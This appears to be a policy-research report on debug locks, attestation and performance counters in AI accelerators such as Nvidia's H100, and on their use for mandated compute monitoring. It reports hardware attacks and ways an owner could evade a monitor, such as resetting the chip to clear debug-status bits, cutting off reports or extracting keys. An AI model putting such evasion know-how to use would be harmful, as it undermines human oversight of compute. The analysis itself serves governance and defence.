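These designs limit a chip's ability to destroy itself. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, a serious security alert can disable the chip until someone turns the power off and on again. Moving a chip permanently to the SCRAP state requires a deliberate command. The self-disabling enclosure that Petrie and Aarne want would deter a determined owner more strongly, but a false alarm would do far more damage.

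### Repair or permanent safety

A maker that plans to diagnose faulty chips after customers return them has to keep a way to unlock debug access. If it moves an OpenTitan chip to the PROD_END state, there is no unlock code to steal, but it can never use the debug port to find out why the chip failed. That may be acceptable for a cheap part, but a fault in one expensive accelerator could also be present in thousands of others, so being unable to diagnose it could matter much more.

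Erasing a chip before unlocking debug access protects the owner's software and data but also removes evidence. A fault that appears only with that software and data may be difficult to reproduce on an empty chip. Silicon Labs presents access without erasure as particularly useful in failure analysis because the engineer can examine the memory as it was after the fault. The owner then has to trust the engineer with the memory's contents.

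Arm recommends making two kinds of device to avoid part of the problem. Development devices let authorised engineers debug secure software but contain only test data, while production devices contain the real secrets and never allow such debugging. This works when a fault also occurs on a development device. It would not help an inspector who needed to know what a particular production chip had done.

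A chip maker that keeps debug access has to protect the signing key for as long as the chips are in use. It can store the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without releasing the key, and run an online service that issues tokens to authorised engineers. In the AI industry, Nvidia uses signed debug tokens. Silicon Labs warns customers that signing tokens on the chip being debugged, without a hardware security module, could expose the private key.

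A debug lock may also need repair after the chip is made. Trusted Firmware-M's *ADAC implementation for RSE platform*, which applies Arm's method in open-source firmware, explains that the first code a chip runs can't be changed after manufacture, so a flaw in an authentication check there would be permanent. The designers considered it ideal to check and apply permissions together during start-up, where later tampering could not affect them, but they put the check in later software so that a maker could update it. Designers of a mandated monitor would face the same choice between protecting the check from tampering and being able to fix it.

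Arm notes that cryptographic algorithms, including those used for signatures, are eventually broken, and tells designers to plan for replacements. Its 2022 specification listed no signature method designed to resist quantum computers, but Arm's *adac-rs*, a set of software tools for the same protocol, now supports one, ML-DSA. Older chips can use ML-DSA only if their makers can update the code that checks signatures.

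### One key for every chip or one for each

Suppose a maker sells 100,000 accelerators and protects debug access to all of them with one password. Every repair centre can use it, but one careless technician could expose the entire product line. If each chip has its own password, the same mistake exposes only one accelerator. However, the maker then has to keep a record of 100,000 passwords, and a thief who broke in and copied it could unlock every chip.

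OpenTitan uses both shared and unique unlock codes, depending on what a chip contains at the time. The same code opens every blank chip for its first tests, because the chips hold no owner secrets to steal at that stage. Once a chip is in normal use, reopening it requires a code unique to that chip.

With public-key signatures, every chip can contain the same public key, which is useless to a thief, and the maker can issue certificates that each work on only one chip. A technician who loses the private key for such a certificate exposes only that chip. The maker can keep its root private key offline and sign everyday certificates with intermediate keys, whose permissions it can restrict. In Arm's format, however, a certificate that leaves the chip's serial number blank applies to any chip that meets its other conditions, so a maker that issues certificates carelessly could let one technician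 unlock many chips.

The root private key remains the greatest risk. Anyone who stole it could authorise access to every chip that accepts it, up to the limits the maker had fixed in the hardware. Replacing it would be difficult, since Arm advises allowing changes to the stored public key only in very specific cases, such as a full update of the root of trust. For a regulator, which key an inspector holds would therefore matter at least as much as how the chips are locked. A country might accept a foreign inspector whose certificate unlocked 20 listed chips in one data centre, but it would have much more reason to object if a foreign government held a root key for every accelerator the country had bought.

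### What a reporting function could reuse

Graded permissions would transfer well to monitoring AI accelerators. A designer could assign one of Arm's 128 permission bits to reading a compute meter and give the regulator a certificate for that bit alone. The designer would have to build a separate path to the meter, because the existing permissions for watching the chip reveal too much. Arm's protocol could then reject any request for wider access, even if the regulator's signature was valid.

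Authorising debug access device by device could also work for AI accelerators. Shortly before a visit, an inspector could receive credentials that work only on a random sample of chips. Erasing memory before granting access suits inspections in which an owner hands over an accelerator for a laboratory to check for unauthorised hardware changes. The owner's model and data would be gone before the laboratory opened the debug port. Any record of past work in the erased memory would also be lost, so a meter's total would have to be stored elsewhere.

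Trusted Firmware-M requires a chip's signed attestation report to change if anyone has enabled debugging of its confidential-computing system. A remote verifier could then reject readings from a chip whose debug port was open, since someone might have altered the meter.

The signed unlock doesn't provide the report itself. In Arm's protocol, the computer proves its authority to the chip, and the specification leaves proof of the chip's identity to other methods. The optional first step returns a serial number and life-cycle state, but without a signature. The computer also has to start every exchange, so an owner could stop the reports by disconnecting it, without breaking any lock.

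The two functions also require different keys inside the chip. A debug lock that uses public-key signatures needs only the maker's public key, so an owner would gain nothing by taking the chip apart and reading it. A chip that signs reports has to contain a private key, which its owner could spend the chip's whole working life trying to extract.

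## Debug access and self-reporting in today's AI accelerators

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs already contain a private key for signing reports about themselves. Customers can use these reports to check a GPU's identity, firmware and settings, including whether debug access is on. This attestation system is therefore a closer precedent for mandated reporting than a debug port alone. But the reports don't show how much computing the GPU has done, and Nvidia's most secure mode switches off the counters that could supply that figure.

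### Who issues debug tokens and what they open

Nvidia's public documents describe debug tokens most fully for its network adapters, the cards that connect servers in a data centre. According to *mlxtokengenerator*, Nvidia's guide to the tool that prepares the tokens, an engineer generates a request file for the device. A dedicated server then signs the file, and the engineer applies the signed token to the device. For some types of token, the request includes a challenge from the device, much as in Arm's protocol.

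The guide doesn't name the signing server's operator, but Nvidia appears to reserve at least some of this power for itself. Nvidia's *Secure Firmware Update* explains how customers can install their own signing keys on an adapter. Under the prescribed settings, a customer's key can approve firmware but can't be used for "CS tokens" ("CS" is apparently short for customer support).

An adapter's secure firmware normally blocks commands that could alter the firmware or otherwise endanger security. With a customer-support token, an engineer can write to the adapter's control registers, copy out the queues it uses to exchange data with the server, and run a fuller trace. The token unlocks only a limited set of functions, and others, including direct access to the flash memory that holds the firmware, remain blocked.

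Nvidia has also defined debug tokens for GPUs. The source code for its server-management software lists GPUs, the switches that link them and two generations of network adapter among the devices that can receive a token. A token request contains the device's identifier, its firmware version and a 32-byte challenge. The software can check whether a debug session is active and how much time remains, and it can erase tokens. The code doesn't show what access a token gives to a GPU or which customers can obtain one.

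Nvidia's *Operational Security Requirements* covers the GB200, a system that combines GPUs with Nvidia's Grace CPUs. It requires an operator who has used a debug token on a compute tray (one of the servers in a GB200 rack) to remove the token and factory-reset the permanent storage of the tray's two management controllers and its CPUs. Nvidia gives no reason, but someone with debug access could have changed stored settings or left software behind. An operator that wanted to weaken a mandated monitor could skip the reset, so a regulator would need evidence of the reset from the hardware itself.

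### Reading debug status in a signed report

Nvidia has designed a signed record of debug use for its network adapters. Nvidia's *ConnectX-7 Measurements* lists the values in the adapter's attestation report. A version of the report planned for future firmware includes a field for debug tokens. For each of three token types, one bit shows whether anyone has applied a token of that type since the last reset, and another shows whether one is in use now.

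The expected value is all zeros. Four of the bits are enough to show what a verifier might see:

| Situation | Debug-firmware token in use | Debug-firmware token applied | Support token in use | Support token applied | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No token since the last reset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Support token in use | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Support session over, no reset yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
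| Debug-firmware token in use | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Suppose a verifier receives a report with the value 1. It checks the signature, then finds that the value does not match the expected 0. A value of 1 means that nobody is debugging the adapter now, but someone has done so since it last restarted. The verifier could reject the adapter until the operator resets it and explains the debug session.

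Because the bits cover only the period since the last reset, an operator could debug the adapter, restart it and then present a report that shows no debugging. Hashes elsewhere in the report might reveal altered firmware, but not a debug session that only read data.

A permanent count of debug sessions would close the gap. Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Measurements*, which covers a newer adapter, lists the same status bits and adds a record containing a "ratchet" value, which usually means a counter that only goes up. Nvidia's management code includes a command that erases all tokens and advances such a counter. Neither the document nor the code indicates that ordinary use of a token advances the counter, so a verifier couldn't rely on it as a history of debugging.

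These devices are network adapters, which carry data between servers but don't train or run the model. Nvidia's documentation is less detailed for GPUs. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the facts that a verifier can state after checking a GPU's report. One claim, "dbgstat", shows whether the GPU's debug facilities are enabled or disabled. Intel (2026) published a sample result for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in which the value is "disabled". The claim doesn't identify a token or show whether anyone used one earlier.

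Even this single field could be useful to a regulator, because a GPU's debug settings are not always safe. For example, the vulnerability CVE-2025-23301 could let an attacker set an unsafe debug access level on some Nvidia systems.

### How H100 attestation works

Nvidia built GPU attestation for confidential computing. The typical user is a company that rents a GPU in someone else's data centre and doesn't want the operator to see its model or data. The company runs its work in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer that the server's CPU isolates from the operator's software. Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 was the first GPU to extend this protection beyond the CPU.

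Before sending any secrets, the customer needs to know that the GPU is genuine, runs approved firmware and has its protections switched on. Nvidia outlines the process in an introduction to the H100's confidential mode, and Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, add technical detail:

1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100. It keeps the matching public key to create the GPU's certificate.
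2. When the GPU starts, it uses secure boot and also records a hash of the firmware, known as a measurement. Engineers call this recording measured boot.
3. The customer's virtual machine opens an encrypted session with the GPU and requests a report. The request includes a fresh challenge number that the GPU must put in the report.
4. The GPU signs a report containing its identity, the measurements and its current security settings.
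5. A verifier checks the signature and the certificate. It also asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked the certificate.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version of the firmware and driver.
7. If everything matches, the virtual machine allows programs to use the GPU.

The measurements cover the GPU's start-up firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, according to an answer in the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* They don't cover the driver itself, which runs on the CPU. The CPU's own attestation can fill part of this gap with a signed measurement of the software loaded when the virtual machine starts. A regulator who knew the hash of an approved program could in principle confirm that a machine had started with that program,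 but not how long it ran or what data it received later.

A GPU can also fail attestation when nobody has tampered with it. Nvidia can repair some Hopper GPUs by setting fuses that permanently disable a faulty memory channel. The repair changes the measurements, and older drivers didn't recognise the new values as legitimate, so repaired GPUs could fail, as Nvidia explained in an advisory. Under a mandate, such a failure could look like a violation.

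The same functions exist in GPUs made for export. Nvidia's release notes list firmware that supports confidential mode on the H20 and H800, two Hopper models it designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. Those chips could therefore produce a signed report of their identity and firmware without new hardware.

### Who runs the checks

Nvidia performs most of the functions on which the result depends:

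| Function | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Installing the private key and issuing the certificate | Nvidia |
| Publishing reference values | Nvidia |
| Reporting revoked certificates | Nvidia |
| Verifying the report | Nvidia's online service, or software run by the customer or another company |
| Deciding whether to trust the GPU | The customer |

Intel's verification service checks the CPU's evidence itself but normally forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, and it issues no result if Nvidia's service is unavailable. Intel also has a verifier that customers can run locally, but it still needs reference values and revocation data from Nvidia. For network devices, Nvidia also vouches for the hardware and supplies the reference values, although other organisations can build their own verifiers.

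A regulator could therefore run its own verifier and still have to rely on Nvidia to know which firmware to trust. If Nvidia approved firmware that misreported the GPU's state, and published matching reference values, the report would still pass. This might not worry a US agency that already relies on Nvidia for information about its products. A foreign government that suspected the company of acting under American pressure would need to inspect the firmware and perhaps the chip design.

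Such an inspection would be hard to do from public information. Gu and colleagues had to piece together the H100's protections from patents, presentations, experiments and the one open-source component, a part of the driver. They found that Nvidia's patents describe one internal processor producing the attestation report, while a company presentation describes a different one doing so. An independent evaluator would have to know which component signs the report, though the difference doesn't affect a customer's use of it.

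Confidential computing is in one way a better precedent than an ordinary debug lock, because its designers treat the machine's operator as a possible attacker, including one with physical access. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, say Nvidia aims to stop an operator from reading data by tapping the connection between the CPU and GPU, but they exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Gu and colleagues' example of an excluded attack is opening the GPU's package to probe its internal connections. A state or large company might try a similar attack to extract a signing key.

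Excluding denial of service also has different consequences under a mandate. If an operator blocks attestation, a cloud customer can withhold its secrets and rent a GPU elsewhere, but a regulator would receive no report. The operator also controls whether confidential mode is on.

Cloud attestation works partly because the customer is separate from the operator and wants an honest answer. A large AI developer that owns both its GPUs and its model has no outside operator to guard against.

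### Blackwell and larger systems

Large models need many GPUs working together. Nvidia's Hopper generation supports a protected mode for eight GPUs in one server, but it does not encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts this traffic and lets up to eight GPUs share one confidential virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this protection as covering the CPU, the GPUs and the connections between them.

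Training runs can use thousands of GPUs, but Intel's service accepts at most eight in a single request, so one check of 100,000 GPUs would take at least 12,500 requests. Software could automate this, but even a small rate of false failures would produce many cases to investigate.

Some of Nvidia's larger products also lack confidential mode. According to release notes from May 2026, Nvidia's *gpu-admin-tools* rejects attempts to enable the mode on the GB200 and GB300 as unsupported. A rule that relied on confidential mode would therefore exclude those systems until Nvidia added support.

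A regulator might not need the full confidential mode to obtain a report. Employees of Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia are drafting a common format for combined CPU and GPU attestation in Microsoft's cloud. Their draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes reports for confidential workloads from "infrastructure attestation", for which the GPU can respond through a separate management channel. An inspector who needed to check only the GPU's identity and firmware might be able to use that channel.

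Kostal and colleagues warn that a result reflects the machine's security only at the time the evidence was collected. If someone later adds a GPU, for instance, the whole check has to start again. Their format also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink, so it doesn't yet fit a model spread across eight connected Blackwell GPUs.

A customer typically checks a GPU once, when a job starts, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. A cloud customer mainly wants to know whether it can safely hand over a decryption key, so one check may be enough. A regulator following a training run for months would have to repeat the check, preferably at times the operator couldn't predict.

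Nvidia also measured how much confidential mode slows a large language model running on its B300 GPUs. Output fell by 1.0 to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the text. At the upper end, producing the same output would take about 8% more GPU time, which is above the 5% cost threshold that Petrie and Aarne roughly guessed for a required device. The test covered running a finished model, so the slowdown during training could differ. Requesting an occasional report should slow the GPUs much less than keeping confidential mode on.

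### Why confidential mode turns off the counters

Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia's confidential mode disables JTAG on the GPU and restricts the server's management controller to anonymous information about the card's health. Without these limits, an operator could use maintenance tools to bypass the encryption.

Nvidia also disables the performance counters. Someone who reads them could infer what the GPU is doing without seeing the data directly. An operator who watched memory traffic closely, for example, might be able to tell when a customer's model was answering a request and how long the answer was. Developers still need the counters to find out why a program runs slowly, so Nvidia provides a separate mode for them:

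| Mode | Confidential protection | Performance counters |
|---|---|---|
| Off | None | Available |
| On | Full | Disabled |
| DevTools | Partial | Available |

Nvidia's documents differ on how much protection remains in DevTools mode. Its introduction to the H100 says the mode disables security protections, but Nertney and Mandakolathur's later white paper says all the encrypted paths stay on and only access to the counters changes. In either case, the attestation report shows that the GPU is in DevTools mode, so a customer can refuse to send it secrets.

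Ansari, citing a RAND analysis, notes that the H100 can already count arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. Some proposals would use these counters to measure computation, and designers could add logic that stops the GPU at a licensed maximum. But a regulator can't read the counters when a developer uses full confidential mode to protect its model. Switching to DevTools mode makes the readings available but removes some of that protection.

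The signed report would not include the readings either. The claims Nvidia lists for GPUs include the model, firmware version, secure-boot setting and debug status, but no count of operations. Software outside the GPU would have to collect the total and pass it on, and an owner who controlled that software could change the total.

A counter that released only a running total once a day could avoid much of the conflict, because it would reveal far less about a customer's work than one that an operator can read many times a second. Nvidia would have to keep this total available in confidential mode, prevent the owner from resetting it, and include it in the signed report. Those changes would require at least new firmware, and perhaps new hardware.

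Intel's CPUs provide a partial model for such a design. In the format described by Kostal and colleagues, a verifier can use the evidence from an Intel confidential virtual machine to check whether the machine may use performance monitoring and whether it is in debug mode, in which the server's host software can read its private memory. Intel thus permits performance counters alongside confidential computing. However, the permission is for the virtual machine and doesn't give an outside regulator the counter readings.

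Ansari suggests adapted counters for domestic rules when cloud providers cooperate, and a separate, physically protected processor for international verification. The domestic option would be quicker, but on today's GPUs it would cover only work run outside full confidential mode. Hospitals and banks that process private records might be among the users least able to give up that mode.

A verifier could also try to detect activity without relying on the counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tests whether timing and memory behaviour can indicate real computing activity when neither the GPU nor its host is trustworthy. The method produces statistical signs of activity, which might reveal that a supposedly idle GPU was in heavy use, but they are a weaker basis for a legal threshold set as an exact number of operations.

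### Other makers and fleet software

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes Nvidia's GPUs as the only accelerators with confidential computing then entering large-scale use. Only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered H100s in confidential mode for production work. That mode depends on CPU protections from AMD and Intel, whose processors can also attest to their own state. None of this shows how AMD, Google or Intel lock debug access on their own AI accelerators, or whether those chips can sign a similar report on their state.

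Operators of large data centres also collect much information without confidential computing. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence, which can check where GPUs are, and a management system called Mission Control. For the GB200, Nvidia lists measurements of electrical circuits, coolant leaks, NVLink connections, power supplies, cooling equipment and GPUs.

Some of this data could help a regulator recognise a large training run. O'Gara and colleagues suggest looking at the number of accelerators involved and checking for steady use near peak capacity and characteristic communication patterns. Power and NVLink measurements may show signs of all three. But the operator collects these measurements for its own use, and a regulator who received only the operator's copy might not notice that several racks were missing from it.

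## Laboratory tests of debug locks

A laboratory test can show whether a debug lock on a particular device holds against a particular attacker with a given level of access. The most detailed public tests used small open-source designs, whose locks anyone can read in full. Expert reviewers and automated tools each missed faults that the other found. Other studies found that protecting test access usually adds little to a chip's area. These results do not establish how well a lock on an AI accelerator would resist the accelerator's owner.

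*Secure JTAG Implementation Using Schnorr Protocol* (Das, Da Rolt and colleagues, 2013) describes a debug lock designed against an attacker who can reach the JTAG port. The attacker may be a person posing as a legitimate tester, or a counterfeit chip trying to obtain a firmware update. The design therefore makes both sides prove their identity, each with a private key that it never reveals. This goes further than Arm's protocol, in which only the outside computer proves its authority, and it gives a precedent for a chip identifying itself through its debug port.

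The identification method has a mathematical proof of security. But Das and colleagues assume that nobody can extract the private key from the chip's memory, and they exclude software bugs and most leaks through the chip's physical behaviour. An owner who wanted to falsify a chip's reports would probably start with those weaknesses.

### The Hack@DAC 2018 competition

In the 2018 Hack@DAC competition, 54 teams searched two chip designs for security faults. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2018) describes how the organisers, who included engineers from Intel, prepared the competition. They added password locks to the JTAG modules of two open-source microcontrollers, PULPino and PULPissimo, then planted faults in the locks and elsewhere. They based many of these faults on flaws reported in commercial products. One stated security goal was that the JTAG module should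 resist an attacker with physical access.

The teams worked from the designs' source code and could use any method. The contest ran for about three months, but the final round, on the more complex PULPissimo, lasted only eight hours.

The organisers list 31 faults in PULPissimo, some of which the open-source design already contained. The teams found 19 between them, mainly by reading code and running simulations. The organisers also tried formal verification, in which an engineer states a rule that the design must obey, such as "no debug command works before the correct password arrives", and a program searches for any way to break it. Formal verification found 15 of the faults, including eight that the teams also found. Both the teams and formal verification missed the remaining five.

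Seven of the 31 faults affected debug access:

| Fault | Teams | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the password-checking logic | Missed | Found |
| Lock checks only 31 of the password's 32 bits | Missed | Found |
| Debug register accessible while the processor is halted | Found | Found |
| Password check does not reset after a success | Found | Found |
| Reset of the debug unit does not work | Found | Missed |
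| Password fixed in the design | Found | Missed |
| JTAG interface lacks password protection | Found | Missed |

The teams found five of the seven flaws in the debug interfaces and formal verification found four, but together they found all seven. This result was better than for the design as a whole, perhaps because some teams examined the debug interfaces first. Evaluators of a mandated monitor would have good reason to use both methods.

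A count of faults doesn't show how serious they are. Checking 31 bits instead of 32 reduces the number of possible passwords from about 4.3 billion to 2.1 billion, which weakens the lock only slightly. *Hunting Security Bugs in SoC Designs* (Bidmeshki, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), by a team from the University of Texas at Dallas, describes a much worse error in PULPino, where the lock compared only eight bits, leaving 256 possibilities. The team also found a second connection that gave similar access to the processor and had no lock.

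PULPino appeared to work normally despite these faults, so a buyer who only used the chip would have had no reason to suspect them. A mandated meter could have a similar weakness if its designers locked the debug port but let ordinary maintenance software access the meter's register.

### Why reviewers and tools missed faults

The organisers think the teams missed the error in PULPissimo's password-checking logic partly because many other faults in the same circuit masked it. Bidmeshki and colleagues also had no time left for formal verification, and they didn't know which faults to look for.

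The organisers knew what the faults were when they ran their formal tools, but they could express only 17 of the 31 as rules that the tools could check. Evaluators of a real product would start without that knowledge, so the score of 15 out of 31 is a favourable estimate of what those tools could do for them.

The size of the design was another obstacle. To check for one fault, an overlap between two components' memory addresses, an engineer had to consider 91 modules and 6,685 lines of code. Formal tools can run out of memory on problems this large, so engineers leave out parts of the design they think are irrelevant. Dessouky and colleagues warn that a search which then finds no fault is inconclusive, because the engineer may have left out a relevant part.

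Three of the five faults that both methods missed were in PULPissimo's cryptographic unit. One was that the unit kept its key in unprotected memory. Firmware determined where the key was stored, so reviewers who studied only the hardware design couldn't see the problem. An evaluator of an AI accelerator would likewise need both the hardware design and the firmware, neither of which Gu and colleagues had in full when they studied the H100.

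Specialised tools may improve these results. The winning team at a later, 33-hour Hack@DAC used a commercial security tool as well as reading code and writing tests, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Hacking SoC IP Under Pressure*. However, one member worked for the toolmaker, and the team had been among the top scorers a year earlier without that member. Researchers have also begun to apply language models to hardware faults. *Self-HWDebug* (2024) covers several classes of fault, including debug interfaces that lack proper access control. An evaluator today would probably do better than the teams did in 2018.

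Finding faults before manufacture matters because a chip's circuits can't be changed afterwards. Firmware can sometimes work around a fault. Dessouky and colleagues note that when it can't, the manufacturer may have to recall the product.

### What protection costs

Test access can expose a chip's secrets, including encryption keys and details of its design. *A Survey on Security Threats and Countermeasures in IEEE Test Standards* cites several practical attacks in which unprotected test access put an entire system at risk. Another component on the same test chain may also be able to read or alter data as it passes.

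One defence is to encrypt the test data. Valea, Da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Stream vs Block ciphers for scan encryption*, tried several ciphers on the scan chains of five circuits. Scan chains are rows of storage cells through which a tester can load or read a circuit's internal state. Encryption increased chip area by 0.28% to 25.66% and test time by less than 1%, and the tests still detected as many manufacturing faults as before.

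The range is wide partly because a given cipher takes up about the same area whatever it protects. The smallest, Trivium, occupied about 5,400 square micrometres, which was 2.88% of a small encryption circuit but 0.28% of LEON3, a processor ten times as large. These figures exclude the random number generator that the Trivium design needs. Adding one to a chip that lacks it would take roughly another 31,200 square micrometres and raise the totals to about 19.5% and 1.9%.

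Locks on the test interface itself have had similar overheads. *A Secure Test Wrapper Design against Internal and Boundary Scan Attacks* (Li and Chiu, 2012) reports a 5% increase in the area of an encryption core. *A Secure JTAG Wrapper for SoC Testing and Debugging* (Yeh, Lu and Lee) reports a 0.49% increase for a small processor. The second paper's lock gives false responses to anyone who sends unauthorised test data, which could confuse an inspector who had made an honest mistake.

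Public-key locks need more circuitry if the chip does all the cryptography in dedicated hardware. *Research on Secure JTAG Debugging Model Based on Schnorr Identity Authentication Protocol* (2020) reports a lock that uses 47,930 logic gates. A chip that already has a security processor can avoid much of this circuitry. Vafaei, Saha and colleagues, in *Cultivating Security* (2025), used firmware on such a processor to check certificates and added only the circuits that enforce the permissions. They report that this increased area by 0.8% and dynamic power by 2%, although their component figures imply closer to 0.9% and 2.8%. They do not report any attempt to break the lock.

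An AI accelerator is far larger than any of these chips, so a lock would take up a much smaller share of it. Its cost would probably fall well below the 1 to 2% that Petrie and Aarne guessed would be a significant burden. But the lock is only one part of a monitoring system, and these studies don't cover the cost of a reliable meter or a tamper-resistant enclosure.

A debug lock can also prevent a chip's own manufacturer from debugging it. *Resolving Reset Failures in Chipset Using Optical and Physical Probing Techniques* (2025) describes a new chipset with a fault that ruined more than 10% of production. The hardware authentication had failed too, which blocked all the built-in debug functions, so engineers had to investigate by other means.

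### Testing chips already in use

A chip can leave the factory with a working monitor and develop a fault years later. Mulhem, Ewert and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software/Hardware Hybrid In-Field Testing for System-on-Chip*, propose a way for a remote tester to check a chip in the field without seeing its internal state:

1. The tester sends the chip a number called a seed.
2. The chip expands the seed into a series of test patterns and applies them to the component under test.
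3. The chip combines the component's responses with a secret key unique to that chip, and hashes the result into a short code.
4. The tester compares the code with the one that a sound chip would produce. Other stored codes correspond to particular faults.

In one benchmark, 49,140 bits of responses were reduced to a 256-bit code. Mulhem and colleagues put the chance that a faulty response produces the same code as a correct one at 1 in 2¹²⁸, which is negligible.

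The prototype ran on a programmable chip, with PULPissimo as the processor. The hash circuit used 3,618 of the chip's basic logic units, and the pattern generator used 59. Together these equal 7.6% of the 48,639 units that PULPissimo occupied. Many modern chips already contain a hash circuit, so they would need only the pattern generator, which would add about 0.1%.

This design, like Nvidia's attestation, is closer to mandated reporting than an ordinary debug lock is. A regulator might use such a test to check that a meter's circuits still worked as designed, but the test would not show what the accelerator had computed.

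The owner's role would also require changes to the test. The tester would have to use each seed only once, so that an owner couldn't replay an old answer, and would need separate expected answers for every chip. For 100,000 accelerators with 1,000 seeds each, the expected answers alone would take up about 3.2 gigabytes. A file that size is easy to store, but anyone who stole it could forge the chips' answers.

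### From one sample to thousands of accelerators

The Hack@DAC teams studied source code, which can't show how well a finished chip withstands physical tampering. In November 2026, *Shoot on (Core)Sight* reported that researchers with specialist equipment and physical possession of an RP2350, a recent microcontroller, had restored debug access that the chip's settings had disabled.

One successful attack is enough to disprove a claim that a lock is unbreakable, but it doesn't show what it would cost to defeat the same lock on thousands of chips. Suppose that each attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p*, and destroys a chip worth *V* if it fails. Leaving aside the equipment, the average cost of each success is

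(*c* + (1 − *p*) × *V*) ÷ *p*

In this example, an accelerator is worth $30,000, an attempt to break its lock costs $1,000, and a failed attempt destroys the chip. If 90% of attempts succeed, each success costs about $4,400. If only half succeed, each success costs $32,000, which is more than the chip is worth. For 2,400 successes, the number of chips in the Malaysian smuggling case, the total would be about $10.7 million at the higher success rate and $77 million at the lower one. A demonstration on one sample can't distinguish between these cases because it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the success rate.

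The calculation no longer applies if the attacker obtains a secret that every chip shares. Testing whether breaking one chip makes the next easier to break could be more useful to a regulator than measuring how long the first one takes to break.

The studies also didn't test any AI accelerators, and results from small chips transfer poorly to them. The results could overstate or understate how easily an accelerator's debug lock can be bypassed. An accelerator's maker can afford stronger protection, and the chip's more complex packaging may make physical attacks harder. But an accelerator also has more firmware and more connections, any of which could contain a way around the lock.

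A failed attack does not prove that a lock is secure. No team found the error in PULPissimo's password-checking logic, even though the source code was open and there was a prize. If reviewers examined an accelerator's lock and found no flaws, a regulator would still need to know how long they had looked, what access they had, and whether they had tried the attacks an owner could attempt in private.

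## Debug faults found in products already sold

Companies have sold phones, cloud servers and AI systems with debug access open or badly locked. In several cases the chip had a working lock, but a company further down the supply chain left it open. Testing the lock alone would have missed this. Firmware updates can usually correct a bad setting, but they can't correct a fault in the silicon or make a leaked key secret again.

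### A recognised weakness

MITRE's weakness category CWE-1191 covers chips that don't properly check whether a user is authorized to access internal registers and test modes through a physical debug port. Four Intel engineers submitted the category in 2019. MITRE included it in its list of the most important hardware weaknesses in 2021 and again in 2025, which suggests that the industry had not solved the problem. A related category, CWE-1244, covers chips that expose an internal component at the wrong debug access level.

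One index of CVE, the public catalogue of reported vulnerabilities, lists 29 under CWE-1191. An entry from June 2025 covers three Advantech devices on which someone with physical access could use the JTAG port to insert or change firmware. The total is small for an interface that MITRE describes as present in nearly every product, but it includes only reported vulnerabilities. Finding out how many ports are open would require checking devices one by one.

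### Permissions left on in Arm devices

Ning and Zhang, in *Understanding the Security of ARM Debugging Features* (2019), made such a check on 11 devices. They read the default state of Arm's four debug permissions. Every device had at least some of them on:

| Kind of device | Checked | All four on | Some on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development boards | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Small computers for connected devices | 1 | 1 | 0 |
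| Cloud servers | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Phones | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **11** | **8** | **3** |

Open permissions make sense on a development board, but seven of the other nine products also had all four enabled. One of the seven was the Raspberry Pi 3, which had sold more than nine million units by March 2018.

These settings mattered more because using them did not require a cable. Since the ARMv7 generation, one processor on an Arm chip has been able to debug another. The permissions depend on which software is being debugged, but not on the privileges of whoever is debugging it. Ning and Zhang showed that someone who controlled a device's ordinary operating system could therefore reach its secure software without touching the device or exploiting a software bug. They ran their own code at the highest privilege level on an Arm development board and obtained a protected fingerprint image from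 a Huawei phone.

The owner of an AI server normally controls its operating system. A debug lock that relies on restricting access to the port would not stop an owner who could reach the same functions from software.

Performance counters also leaked information. On ARMv8 processors, they could record events in the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, even when the permission to watch ordinary software was off. A regulator who relied on debug permissions to keep a meter's readings private would have to check that the permissions covered the counters.

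Responsibility for the settings is divided. Arm designs the permission signals but sets no standard for controlling them. Chip companies build the controls, and device makers decide how to use them. Ning and Zhang found public documentation of the controls only for the two development boards, and it was incomplete for one and partly wrong for the other. Buyers of the other products had no documented way to turn the permissions off. A law requiring a locked meter would have to name the company that must lock it, or each could assume another had done so.

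Ning and Zhang reported their findings to Arm, the Raspberry Pi Foundation, and the cloud and phone companies. Those companies alerted their chip suppliers, which were working with the researchers on a practical solution when the paper appeared. Ning and Zhang said that simply switching the permissions off was not an option. *Revisiting ARM Debugging Features* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later proposed a defence.

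### Intel's debug port over USB

Engineers once had to connect a special device to a port on the motherboard to debug an Intel computer through JTAG. Intel introduced the Direct Connect Interface (DCI) with its Skylake processors in 2015. DCI gives access to JTAG through an ordinary USB 3.0 socket, so engineers can diagnose returned machines without opening the case.

In December 2016, researchers from the security company Positive Technologies demonstrated full control of a computer through Intel's Direct Connect Interface (DCI). The company's *Debugging mechanism in Intel CPUs allows seizing control via USB port* says that many computers came with DCI already enabled. Digital Trends' *Intel responds to report about hackers gaining access to a debugging interface* reports Intel's reply that its specification kept DCI off by default, and that enabling it required physical access and the user's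 consent through the BIOS, the computer's start-up firmware.

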